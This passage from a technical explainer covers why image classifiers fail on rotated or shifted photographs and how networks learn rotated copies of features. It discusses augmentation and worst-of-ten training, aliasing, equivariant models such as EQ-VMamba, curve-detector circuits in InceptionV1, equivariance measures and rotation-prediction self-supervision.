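Engstrom and colleagues first tried augmentation, training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with random rotations of up to 30 degrees and random shifts. They also tried worst-of-ten training, which makes ten randomly rotated and shifted copies of each training picture and adjusts the weights using only the copy with the highest error score.

| Training | Upright | Random angle | Worst angle | Worst angle and shift |
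|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 69.3% | 47.3% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.7% | 61.1% | 52.8% |

Here, random augmentation lowered accuracy on upright photographs by 10 points and raised it by only about 2 at the worst angle. On CIFAR-10, the same method lowered upright accuracy by less than 3 points and raised worst-angle accuracy from 24.7% to 76.3%, so results on small pictures can make the method look too good.

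Worst-of-ten training raised worst-angle accuracy on ImageNet by 16 points and left accuracy on upright photographs essentially unchanged. Training takes about six times as long, because the program has to score ten copies for every adjustment.

Voting needs no new training. The program makes several copies of the picture, rotates each by a random angle of up to 15 degrees and shifts it slightly, classifies every copy, and returns the most common label. This can work because the failing angles are scattered, so the classifier may well label copies at nearby angles correctly. If each of eleven copies had an independent 30% chance of a wrong label, more than half of them would be wrong only about 8% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because the copies show the same object and so their errors are not independent.

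With voting, the standard network's accuracy under the worst combination of angle and shift rose from 31.4% to 40.2%, but its accuracy on upright photographs fell from 76.0% to 73.2%. Combining voting with worst-of-ten training gave the best worst-case accuracy, 56.5%, with 74.9% on upright photographs. Classification time grows with the number of copies.

### Does tolerance of tilt have to cost accuracy?

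A network can learn to tolerate tilted photographs without getting worse at upright ones, at least for angles up to 30 degrees. Worst-of-ten training did not lower upright accuracy, while augmentation lowered it by 10 points, even though both used the same network design, photographs and range of rotations and shifts.

Two other figures suggest that much of the loss under augmentation came from a mismatch between training and testing, since the augmented network's training had altered every picture and it never trained on untouched ones. The network did better on photographs at random settings (68.6%) than on untouched ones (66.0%), the reverse of the usual order. Voting over rotated and shifted versions also raised its accuracy on upright photographs from 66.0% to 72.4%, although it lowered the standard network's.

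This does not explain why worst-of-ten training, which also used altered copies, avoided the same mismatch. Worst-of-ten training can also lower accuracy on upright photographs. When it included rotations of up to 40 degrees and larger shifts, the network's upright accuracy was 74.6%, a little below the standard network's. Even the best worst-angle result, 61.1%, is 15 points below accuracy on upright photographs. In these experiments, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the training method, so a loss under one method is weak evidence that the loss is unavoidable.

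### Coarse sampling inside the network

Research on shifts points to one likely source of the ripple. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, by Azulay and Weiss, identifies two reasons why tiny changes to a picture can alter its label. First, networks discard values between layers without regard to where a feature falls. Second, photographers frame their subjects in similar ways.

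Azulay and Weiss tested six networks on ImageNet photographs before and after moving them by one pixel, a change people can't see. When they cropped the photographs as in training, the label changed about 6% of the time in three of the networks. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, it changed 18% to 20% of the time in the same three, and up to 30% in others.

When a network thins out a feature map, a sharp response can survive or vanish depending on its exact position. Blurring the map first spreads each response over its neighbours, so that part of it survives wherever it falls. This works as long as the later steps only multiply and add. But networks also contain thresholds, which set low values to zero. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a row of seven values:

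| Step | Original position | One place to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Responses of a filter | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Set values below 5 to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |

Before the threshold, both rows add up to 8, so averaging over positions would give the same result for each. After it, the sums are 0 and 6, so a shift by one place has removed the feature.

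The effect builds up with depth. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks, repeated thinning reaches a total factor of 60, so the output is certain to stay the same only when the image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels in each direction. Only one in 3,600 possible shifts meets that condition. Networks designed to blur before thinning still changed their label for about 15% of the small photographs on a black background.

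A small rotation also shifts the parts of a picture, although Azulay and Weiss did not rotate their pictures. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 1-degree turn moves the midpoint of each edge by about 2 pixels and a point halfway to the centre by about 1. This changes where each part lands relative to the values that the network keeps, and another degree changes these positions again. Some features will drop out and others reappear, which would make the margin rise and fall from angle to angle. Azulay and Weiss note that their mathematical argument also covers changes that move different regions of a picture by different amounts.

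The fix for shifts does not work for rotations. They trained a network for CIFAR-10 that never discards values between layers, and its output stayed the same under shifts, even for pictures at sizes absent from its training. But its filters would still respond to edges at particular angles, as the vertical-edge filter does. Coarse sampling can help explain why a classifier mislabels a photograph tilted 15 degrees and labels it correctly at 20, but it doesn't explain failures on photographs turned on their side well.

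### Photographers' habits of framing

During training on random crops, a network is equally likely to receive a picture and the same picture moved by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches the network to ignore small shifts, but only in pictures similar to those in the training set. Nearly all of ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. A network can label all of these correctly without learning anything about small, distant terriers.

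To test this, the researchers used a network's features to measure how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, those that closely resembled their neighbours, but it changed the label of the least typical nearly 30% of the time. Three networks of different designs showed much the same pattern, which suggests that it came from the photographs they had in common.

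This argument carries over to rotation more easily than the one about sampling. Photographers may hold the camera level even more consistently than they centre the subject, and random crops vary an object's position and size but not its angle. A tilted photograph is also less typical of the training set than an upright one, so small further changes should affect it more. If so, the orientation prior may both lower the margin and enlarge the ripple as the angle grows.

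Larger training sets and newer designs have reduced the sensitivity to shifts but not removed it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested several models on ordinary ImageNet crops. After a random one-pixel shift, the label stayed the same for 94.5% of photographs with a ResNet-50 and for 97.6% with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. The features that the models computed from the photographs were less stable than the labels. Shifman and Weiss used these features to find each photograph's closest match among 1,300 pictures of the same category. For nearly 40% of photographs, at least one one-pixel shift changed the match DINOv2 found.

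The problem also occurs outside convolutional networks. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined hundreds of trained models and found that transformers can be more equivariant than convolutional networks after training, although their design does less to enforce it. A network's design therefore does not reliably predict its behavior, which is a reason to measure accuracy at each angle.

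### Accuracy by angle in a 2026 model

*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for VMamba, a state-space vision model. A state-space model processes the patches of a picture one after another and updates a running summary at each patch. VMamba follows four routes across the picture and combines the results. Rotating the picture changes the order in which the patches arrive, so the summaries change too. The researchers also built a rotation-equivariant version, EQ-VMamba, whose routes and weights are arranged so that a quarter-turn of the picture only rearranges the internal features.

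They trained both models on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and rotated the test pictures through a full circle in 15-degree steps. VMamba's accuracy fell substantially as the pictures turned. The accuracy of Spectral VMamba, an earlier variant designed for rotation invariance, held steady at quarter-turns but dropped sharply at the angles in between. EQ-VMamba had exactly the same accuracy at every quarter-turn and was the most robust of the three over the whole circle. Its mathematical guarantee covers only quarter-turns, and at other angles, copying the nearest pixel also left jagged edges.

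Quarter-turns avoid these side effects. The following table gives accuracy for the smallest version of each model, with different ranges of rotation augmentation.

| Model and range of rotations in training | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba, none | 88.0% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 76.8% |
| VMamba, up to 30° either way | 87.8% | 77.8% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| VMamba, up to 120° either way | 86.5% | 84.2% | 79.1% | 83.3% |
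| VMamba, up to 180° either way | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| EQ-VMamba, none | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

Without augmentation, VMamba loses 11 to 13 points of accuracy when the pictures are sideways or upside down. Most of its labels are still correct, but the loss is large for a change that alters no pixel values.

The augmented versions' tolerance of rotation closely follows the angles they were trained on. Training with tilts of up to 30 degrees barely helps with quarter-turns. Training with rotations of up to 120 degrees covers both sideways positions, where accuracy rises by more than 6 points, but not the upside-down position, where it rises by about 4. Only training on the full circle brings accuracy in all three positions close together. Because the model's design is the same in all four rows, these differences are strong evidence that the range of training angles matters.

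Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a picture. They scored how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones, from 0 to 100. Rotating the pictures by quarter-turns lowered VMamba's score from 78.4 to 32.7 on street scenes, but only from 53.2 to 53.1 on aerial pictures of Potsdam. The model was trained separately on each kind of picture and used the same four routes for both. Street scenes have the road at the bottom and the sky at the top, while aerial pictures have no fixed top.

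Full-circle augmentation lowered VMamba's accuracy on upright pictures by about 1.5 points. EQ-VMamba was slightly more accurate on upright pictures than the ordinary model, with about a third as many weights, although it took about 1.2 times as long to process a picture. Forcing invariance on the network did not hurt classification here, although Azulay and Weiss had warned that it may do so when photographers' habits are strong. In segmentation, where a region's position can help to identify it, the larger EQ-VMamba scored 39.9 on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, against 41.7 for the ordinary model of the same type.

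Large pre-trained models are sensitive to rotation too. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* tested a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2 on ImageNet, and performance generally fell as the range of angles widened. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that pre-trained vision models still often misclassify rotated pictures, and responds by turning pictures upright before classifying them. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) takes the same approach and includes tests of CLIP on ImageNet at eight angles.

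### People and networks on turned photographs

*Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation make ...* (2016) reports that changes to a picture have the same order of difficulty for people and deep networks. Turning an object to show another side was by far the hardest change, followed by changing its size, rotating it in the plane of the picture, and moving it.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared the accuracy of people and networks on photographs rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog", "chair" or "truck". The short exposure limited how much the brain could reprocess the picture, which the networks could not do at all. To score the networks on the same 16 categories,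 the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels in each one, so confusing two breeds of dog did not count as an error.

Three convolutional networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, lost clearly more accuracy under rotation than people did. But networks trained on rotated photographs, or on one of several other distortions, beat people by a wide margin on that distortion. Ordinary convolutional networks can therefore learn to handle quarter-turns, but recognizing the standard training photographs does not require it. Training on one distortion did not generally help with others.

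By 2021 the best models could match people under these conditions without such special training. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on 17 kinds of altered picture. Models exceeded human accuracy on 12 of them, including rotation. Across all 17, the largest improvements came from training on more pictures, from 14 million to nearly a billion, rather than from more advanced designs.

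Adversarial training made networks more sensitive to rotation. In this method, networks learn from pictures with tiny pixel changes, which an algorithm chooses to mislead them. A 90-degree rotation cut the accuracy of these networks by 50%. Engstrom and colleagues had found a smaller effect on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network scored 21.0% at the worst angle, compared with 24.7% for a standard one. Learning to resist tiny pixel changes evidently does not teach a network to tolerate rotation.

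People and networks can be equally accurate but fail on different photographs. The 2021 experiments measured how much their errors overlap with error consistency, which corrects for agreement by chance. If a person and a network each label 90% of pictures correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same pictures. The more accurate models also made more human-like errors on sketches and silhouettes, but not on rotated photographs, so these networks seem to have reached human accuracy on rotation in a different way than people do.

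The 200-millisecond time limit also matters, because people can normally look at a photograph for as long as they like or tilt their heads. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) removed the limit and found that people clearly outperformed networks, although it tested unusual views of objects rather than flat rotation.

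## Rotated copies of features inside a trained network

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a convolutional network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It is one of the three networks that lost more accuracy under quarter-turns than people did in the 2018 tests by Geirhos and colleagues. Its design includes no rotated filters, but training on ImageNet gave its early layers many groups of near-identical detectors that differ mainly in angle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe these groups and the weights that connect them in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. They found some structure of this kind in every network they studied that was trained on natural pictures.

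These researchers use "neuron" for one filter together with its feature map. After the first layer, a filter has a separate small grid of weights for every feature map in the previous layer. A response in the earlier map raises the neuron's response where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative.

### Ten curve detectors

The best-studied family is in the fifth layer, where ten neurons respond to curved lines and edges, each at a different angle. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) focuses on one of them, neuron 379. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. Curves near the neuron's preferred angle produced the strongest responses. Curves about 45 degrees away gave the neuron a summed input near zero, and curves further away gave it a strongly negative one, which the network sets to zero.

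The researchers also took images that excited one curve detector, rotated them, and recorded the responses of all ten detectors in its family. As one detector's response faded, that of the detector for the next angle rose, and together the ten covered the full circle. The list of ten responses is roughly equivariant, because rotating a curve moves the same values to different places in the list.

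In tests using drawings of curves with controlled angles and radii, barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues found the same fragility in edge detectors as early as the second layer. It may contribute to the failures that Engstrom and colleagues found scattered across rotation angles, although the curve experiments measured neurons' responses and did not test whether the network's labels changed.

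### From edges to circles

Curve detectors depend on simpler detectors in earlier layers. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) catalogues these simpler detectors. The table shows one route through the network.

| Layer | Detector | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple edge | An edge at one angle and position, with a particular side bright |
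| 2 | Complex edge | An edge near one angle, with either side bright and some freedom of position |
| 3 | Line or tiny curve | Several short edges that join up at one overall angle |
| 4 | Early curve | A curve at one angle, and weakly the same curve turned by 180° |
| 5 | Curve | A curve within about 45° of one angle |
| 6 | Large circle | Curves at all angles, each in its proper place |

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced the weights between the early curve detectors and the ten later ones. The later neuron for an arch, a curve that bulges upwards, has a 5-by-5 grid of weights from the early arch detector, with positive values in the shape of an arch and small negative or zero values around them. Its weights from the early detector for the opposite curve, a bowl, are negative along the same path, so a bowl lowers the neuron's response.

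For a curve that bulges to the right, the network uses the same scheme turned by 90 degrees. The early right-hand curve now supplies the positive weights, and their layout has turned as well. If W(a → b) is the grid of weights from neuron a to neuron b, and T replaces a neuron with its rotated counterpart, then approximately

W(Ta → Tb) = T W(a → b),

where T on the right turns the grid. Olah and colleagues chose four detectors with clean weights and even spacing to illustrate this, so the pattern is less tidy across the whole family.

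A circle detector combines the family of curve detectors. It has positive weights for an arch at the top, a bowl at the bottom, and sideways curves at the sides. When the picture turns, the arch becomes a sideways curve and moves to the side, where the weights match it. The circle detector's response therefore hardly changes, even though the response of each curve detector feeding it depends on angle.

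This works only if the later neuron covers all the angles that matter. Suppose that ten curve detectors are spaced 36 degrees apart, and that each one's response falls steadily from 1 at its preferred angle to 0 at 45 degrees away. A later neuron adds up their responses to a single curve. The invented tuning gives these totals:

| Detectors connected | Curve at 36° | Curve at 54° | Curve at 180° |
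|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| All except the one for 36° | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| All except those for 36° and 72° | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |

If one detector is missing, its neighbours still provide a weak response, but if two adjacent detectors are missing, the later neuron does not respond at all to curves between 45 and 63 degrees.

A network does not always need rotated copies of a feature. Bökman and Kahl (2023) point out in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* that if important features appear in several orientations in every picture, a network can detect them in just one orientation and still give the same answer when the picture is rotated. For example, a wheel has an arch at the top however the photographer holds the camera. A network could therefore recognise wheels at every angle with a single arch detector, but this would not work for a dog's head.

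### Features spread over several neurons

The real curve family has two large gaps and some smaller ones between its preferred angles. Cammarata and colleagues note that neurons that respond to curves at two different angles help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found more of the missing angles by studying combinations of neurons.

Gorton used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's responses as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Each pattern is a fixed combination of neurons. Some patterns matched known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at angles for which no single neuron existed. One neuron that responds to two different curves split mainly into a left-hand curve, a right-hand curve and a leftover double curve. The leftover weakened as Gorton required the sums to use fewer patterns. The network therefore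 covers angles more completely than a list of its individual neurons suggests, although Gorton calls this a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic count.

People also chose the original families by eye, and the *Overview* describes them as ad hoc categories, some of which may be just convenient. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automates the search for families. Gorton showed InceptionV1 each ImageNet picture in 32 versions, the original and its mirror image at 16 angles each. A group crosscoder takes the fifth layer's responses to the original picture and learns patterns that predict the layer's responses to all 32 versions.

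Each learned pattern has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version, so comparing the blocks shows which rotations leave the feature unchanged. The blocks of a curve feature matched only after a full turn, while those of a line feature matched after half a turn, as the geometry requires. When Gorton grouped patterns that were rotated or mirrored copies of each other, the groups largely corresponded to the families that researchers had already proposed. This makes it less likely that the families are only a product of how researchers interpreted the features.

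Olah and colleagues also tested a prediction by training a network whose design forced half its neurons to have 16 rotated copies. As predicted, it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur.

### Dog heads that face left or right

In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common. The network has separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, and for a person standing to the left or right of an animal.

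*Zoom In* follows a mirrored pair of dog-head detectors through four layers of InceptionV1. About a hundred of ImageNet's categories are dogs, and the network has many neurons for their parts. One pathway builds up a left-facing head from features such as fur, eyes and snout, and the other builds up a right-facing head. Each pathway suppresses the other through negative weights. A later neuron has positive weights from both, so it responds to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The complex edge detectors in the second layer similarly combine edges that are bright on opposite sides.

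The dog-head neuron still responds when a head is mirrored because it combines pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, both of which are common in the photographs. An upside-down head would need a third pathway, which training is unlikely to produce because photographs of upside-down dogs are rare. Curves, by contrast, appear at every angle in upright photographs, and a single wheel rim contains the whole range.

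This would explain why rotated families are common in early layers and scarce in later ones, but it is an inference from the training pictures that the weights alone cannot confirm. *Zoom In* mentions more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) raises a broader objection, that a diagram of a few chosen connections omits all the others that feed the same neuron. It is then unclear how much of the neuron's original behaviour the diagram preserves.

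Changing the network is a stronger test. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, using the method they had inferred from InceptionV1. The artificial detectors' responses approximated those of the natural ones across a range of radii and angles. This is good evidence about curve detection, but it does not show why a rotated dog gets the wrong label. To investigate that, a researcher could add a copy of the dog-head pathway with its connections turned upside down and check whether the network then labels upside-down dogs correctly. If it did not, the missing pathway could not be the whole explanation.

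### Pictures rebuilt from label scores

Another way to study what a classifier retains is to rebuild the picture from its output. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator, a network that produces pictures, to do this from ImageNet label scores alone. A second network checked whether each result looked natural and matched the scores, and the generator was trained to pass this check while the classifier's weights stayed fixed. The rebuilt pictures preserved much more than the category, including colours, textures and the rough layout of the scene.

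The generator also received random numbers, which filled in details that the scores did not determine. Changing these numbers often mirrored the rebuilt picture from left to right but did not turn it upside down. The scores evidently contain little information about which way an animal faces and more about which way up it is. This fits the dog-head circuit, which merges left and right before the output. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that training on mirrored copies may cause the loss of left-right information.

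The researchers then gave the classifier photographs turned by 90 degrees, rebuilt them from the scores, and turned the results back for comparison. Animals came out "horribly distorted", while textures such as background brush survived fairly well. This would make sense if the classifier tolerates only the angles common in its training photographs, since photographs nearly always show animals upright but show brush at many angles.

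The distortion could have arisen in either network, because the generator had also trained only on upright photographs. Even if the classifier's scores contained everything needed to draw a sideways dog, the generator might not have been able to use them. Training a new generator on the classifier's scores for rotated photographs would help show which network caused the distortion. If the new generator's sideways dogs looked normal, the information must have been in the scores. The rotation test also used a classifier with adversarial training, which made networks more sensitive to quarter-turns in the 2021 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, so an ordinary classifier might do better.

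### Measuring learned equivariance

Inspecting neurons one at a time cannot show how common learned equivariance is across hundreds of models. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* measures how fast a network's output begins to change as a picture begins to turn. If f(x) is the list of label scores for picture x, and R(θ) rotates the picture by angle θ, then the measure starts from

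Lf(x) = d/dθ f(R(θ)x), evaluated at θ = 0.

The error is the average of the squares of these rates over the scores and test pictures, and it is zero for a perfectly invariant classifier. The same calculation works for shifts.

Across 410 classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to have lower errors for both shifts and rotation. Convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly. In a ResNet-50, each layer contributed almost the same share of the error for rotation as for shifts, which suggests a shared cause. According to the paper, that cause is aliasing, the coarse-sampling problem that Azulay and Weiss had described for shifts.

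These results apply to very small rotations and may not extend to quarter-turns. For example, the vertical-edge filter's response to a steady brightness gradient follows a cosine curve as the picture rotates. The curve is flat at zero degrees, so the measured error there would be zero, but the response itself falls to zero at 90 degrees. A large turn is a series of tiny ones, so if the rate of change were zero for every possible picture, including tilted ones, the output could never change. The test photographs are mostly upright, so they test only the start of that series.

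The models were also less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and less still on microscope slides and pictures of the retina. Learned equivariance therefore weakens as pictures differ more from the training photographs. The drop was similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured quarter-turns directly, inside the network as well as at its output. For each feature map, they computed

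E(c, g) = max over c′ of corr( f(gx)_c , g f(x)_c′ ).

Here f(gx)_c is map c for the rotated picture, and g f(x)_c′ is map c′ computed on the upright picture and then rotated. The correlation is high if any rotated map from the upright picture matches map c. Comparing map c only with the same map from the upright picture measures invariance instead. A network with separate detectors for each angle should score high on equivariance and low on invariance.

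Rotated copies of features also appeared in the early and middle layers of a seven-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Researchers trained it separately on upright digits, on randomly turned digits, and on turned digits whose labels also gave the angle. Rotation equivariance in the early and middle layers was about the same each time, and only the last stages differed. This supports the idea that early layers learn rotated copies whatever the task, because upright pictures already contain edges at many angles.

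Their other experiments used photographs, and several measured only shifts:

| Factor | Equivariance to shifts | Equivariance to quarter-turns |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy on ImageNet | Somewhat higher in early and middle layers | Little relation before the final pooling |
| Convolution instead of transformer-style designs | Higher in early and middle layers | Higher in intermediate layers |
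| Augmentation | Higher with random crops or mixed distortions, but not with mirroring | With turned digits, higher only near the output |
| Fewer feature maps per layer | Higher in intermediate layers | Not measured |

The accuracy comparison involved only six models, so it is weak evidence. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that smaller networks learn more equivariance because they have to represent pictures more efficiently. They tested the effect of network size only for shifts, so their results do not establish that a smaller classifier would handle rotation better.

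The study that found an advantage for convolution examined a different stage of the network from the Lie derivative study, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Among the six models, the vision transformer had low rotation equivariance in its intermediate layers but the highest after the final pooling. A network can therefore reach a stable output without having orderly rotated copies of features throughout.

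Transformers can also learn to handle rotation by any angle if the training pictures include it. In the Lie derivative study, a pre-trained vision transformer that was trained further on handwritten digits rotated to every angle had an error rate of 1.14%, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for six networks with rotation built into their design.

### One matrix for every quarter-turn

A network may represent rotation in an orderly way even if no single neuron has a rotated twin. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with synthetic pictures, each containing four simple shapes in four positions. They wrote ψ(x) for a layer's responses to picture x and looked for one matrix M, a fixed grid of multipliers, such that

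ψ(gx) ≈ M ψ(x)

for every picture x, where g is a quarter-turn. Multiplying by M twice should then give the responses to the picture turned by 180 degrees.

They tried this on a convolutional network and a simpler network, both trained on the shapes, and on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. In all three, the learned matrix explained more than 97% of the variation that rotation caused in the responses. The transformer's result is notable because its position codes and patches do not enforce such a rule. But the pictures were much simpler than photographs, so the test does not show that one matrix would work as well for dogs or street scenes.

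A classifier's label can change when a picture is rotated, even if its features change in an orderly way. If w is the list of readout weights for one label, that label's score is w · ψ(x) for the upright picture and approximately w · Mψ(x) for the rotated one. Training on upright photographs does not require the score to stay the same when the features are multiplied by M, so the two scores can differ.

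The toy classifier for picket fences and window blinds is an extreme case. Rotating the picture a quarter-turn swaps the values of the classifier's two features. A matrix that exchanges two numbers therefore explains 100% of the change, but the label still switches.

A researcher could rotate a photograph, multiply the responses of one layer in a trained classifier by the inverse of M, and run the remaining layers as usual. If the original label returned, the earlier layers must have preserved the information needed to produce it, and the error must have come from how the later layers used that information.

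## Networks asked which way up a picture is

If a network's features change in an orderly way when a picture is rotated, a suitable readout should be able to recover the angle from them. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, trained convolutional networks solely to predict this angle. They made four copies of each photograph, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The network received each copy without the original for comparison and returned a probability for each angle.

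The task needs no human labels, because the program knows which rotation it applied. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. Gidaris and colleagues were mainly interested in the features a network would learn from the task, rather than in the angle itself. They expected that the network would have to learn about objects to succeed, and that its features would then help with naming objects too.

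For one photograph, the training error is

loss = −¼ [ log F₀(x₀) + log F₉₀(x₉₀) + log F₁₈₀(x₁₈₀) + log F₂₇₀(x₂₇₀) ],

where x₉₀ is the copy turned by 90 degrees and F₉₀(x₉₀) is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for that copy. The loss is 0 if the network is certain and right every time. A perfectly rotation-invariant network returns the same four probabilities for every copy, so its top answer is right for one copy in four and its loss cannot fall below log 4, about 1.39. The task therefore rewards sensitivity to angle, whereas rotation augmentation discourages it.

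### Why a network can learn the angle

A network can beat one in four only because photographs have an orientation prior. Let p(x) be how often picture x occurs in the collection, and let z be the copy that the network receives. If the program uses all four turns equally often, the probability that it turned z by angle r is

P(r | z) = p(r⁻¹z) / [ p(z) + p(r₉₀⁻¹z) + p(r₁₈₀⁻¹z) + p(r₂₇₀⁻¹z) ],

where r⁻¹z is z turned back by r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a horse on its feet occurs 97 times as often as the same picture in each of the other three positions. The best answer is then the turn that explains how the horse left its feet, with a probability of 97 / (97 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 97%. If all four positions were equally common, each turn would have a probability of 25%, and no network could do better. The accuracy of a rotation predictor can therefore also serve as a test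 of how strongly a collection prefers one angle.

Gidaris and colleagues note that the right answer is rarely in doubt, except in pictures that show only round objects.

The prior matters because the network never receives the original picture. *SSL-R1* (2026) uses rotation prediction to train vision-language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. But it gives the model both the original and a rotated copy, so the model can find the angle by comparing the two, even for an aerial picture with no natural top.

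### What the features are good for

Gidaris and colleagues mapped where their rotation network's features responded most strongly. At each position in a layer, they raised the responses to a power, to make strong ones stand out, and then added them up. The maps highlighted eyes, noses, tails and heads. A network trained to name objects produced maps with roughly the same highlights. A strong response doesn't prove that a region decided the answer, but the overlap would be hard to explain if the rotation network had relied mainly on the borders of the picture.

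The features also worked well for object recognition. On CIFAR-10, the researchers kept the first two blocks of layers from a rotation network fixed and trained a third block to name objects. This network was 91.2% accurate. A network of the same design trained entirely on object labels reached 92.8%, and one whose fixed blocks had random weights reached 72.5%. With fewer than 1,000 labels per category, the rotation network did better than the fully supervised one.

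The gap was wider on ImageNet. An object classifier built on the fourth layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, reached 50.0% accuracy with features learned from predicting rotation, 59.7% with features learned from ImageNet labels, and 27.1% with random features. A network may need to find a dog's head and legs to tell how the picture is rotated, but it doesn't need to recognize the breed, as it does to predict ImageNet's many dog labels.

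Features near the end of the rotation network were much less useful for classifying objects. In a network with four blocks, object classifiers reached 89.1% accuracy with features from the second block, 86.2% with the third and only 61.7% with the fourth. Gidaris and colleagues assume that the later features become specific to the rotation task.

They also varied the angles that the network had to tell apart:

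| Angles in the rotation task | Accuracy at naming objects afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 89.1% |
| All eight multiples of 45° | 88.5% |
| 0° and 180° | 87.5% |
| 90° and 270° | 85.5% |

The network in the last row never received an upright picture during rotation training, which probably explains its lower score on upright test pictures. The differences are small, though, and even this network learned features far better than random ones.

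### Detectors for photo albums

Some engineers want a network to detect the angle of a photograph. Cameras record how the photographer held them, but editing software can delete or ignore that record, the orientation sensor is unreliable when the camera points at the ground, and scanned prints have no record at all. In *Why My Photos Look Sideways or Upside Down?*, Swami, Deshpande and colleagues (2017) took an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, gave it a new output layer with one output for each of four angles, and retrained its later layers on 45,000 photographs at all four angles.

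The detector was right for about 95% of the test photographs from the same collection, SUN397, and for 95% from a separate collection of indoor scenes. Its accuracy was about 91% on holiday photographs and on a collection centred on objects. Human accuracy in an earlier study was 98%. Swami and colleagues attribute the detector's lower scores to things such as animals, kitchen utensils and bicycles, which were rare or absent in its training photographs.

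In *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Joshi and Guerzhoy used VGG-16, a deeper network already trained on ImageNet. It reached 98.5% accuracy on SUN397 but 92.5% on about 250,000 photographs from Flickr, where the subjects and framing vary more.

Older accuracy figures can mislead because many tests contained mostly upright photographs. Ciocca and colleagues reported 92% for a detector based on texture, but 72% of their test photographs were upright and none were upside down. A program that labeled every photograph upright would have scored 72%. When Swami and colleagues tested the method on nearly equal numbers of upright and sideways photographs, accuracy fell to 65%. A version retrained on equal numbers of photographs at all four angles reached 82%, compared with 95% for the convolutional network on the same collection.

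### What gives the angle away

Scene layout was the first cue engineers used. Early detectors measured colours and edge directions in different parts of the picture, and some added detectors for sky, grass and faces. One such system reached 97% on professional stock photographs, while another reached 78% on a different selection from the same stock. Swami and colleagues attribute the higher figure to its test set, which contained mostly typical scenes. Colour is a good guide when a scene has blue sky at the top, but it is of little use in a cluttered room.

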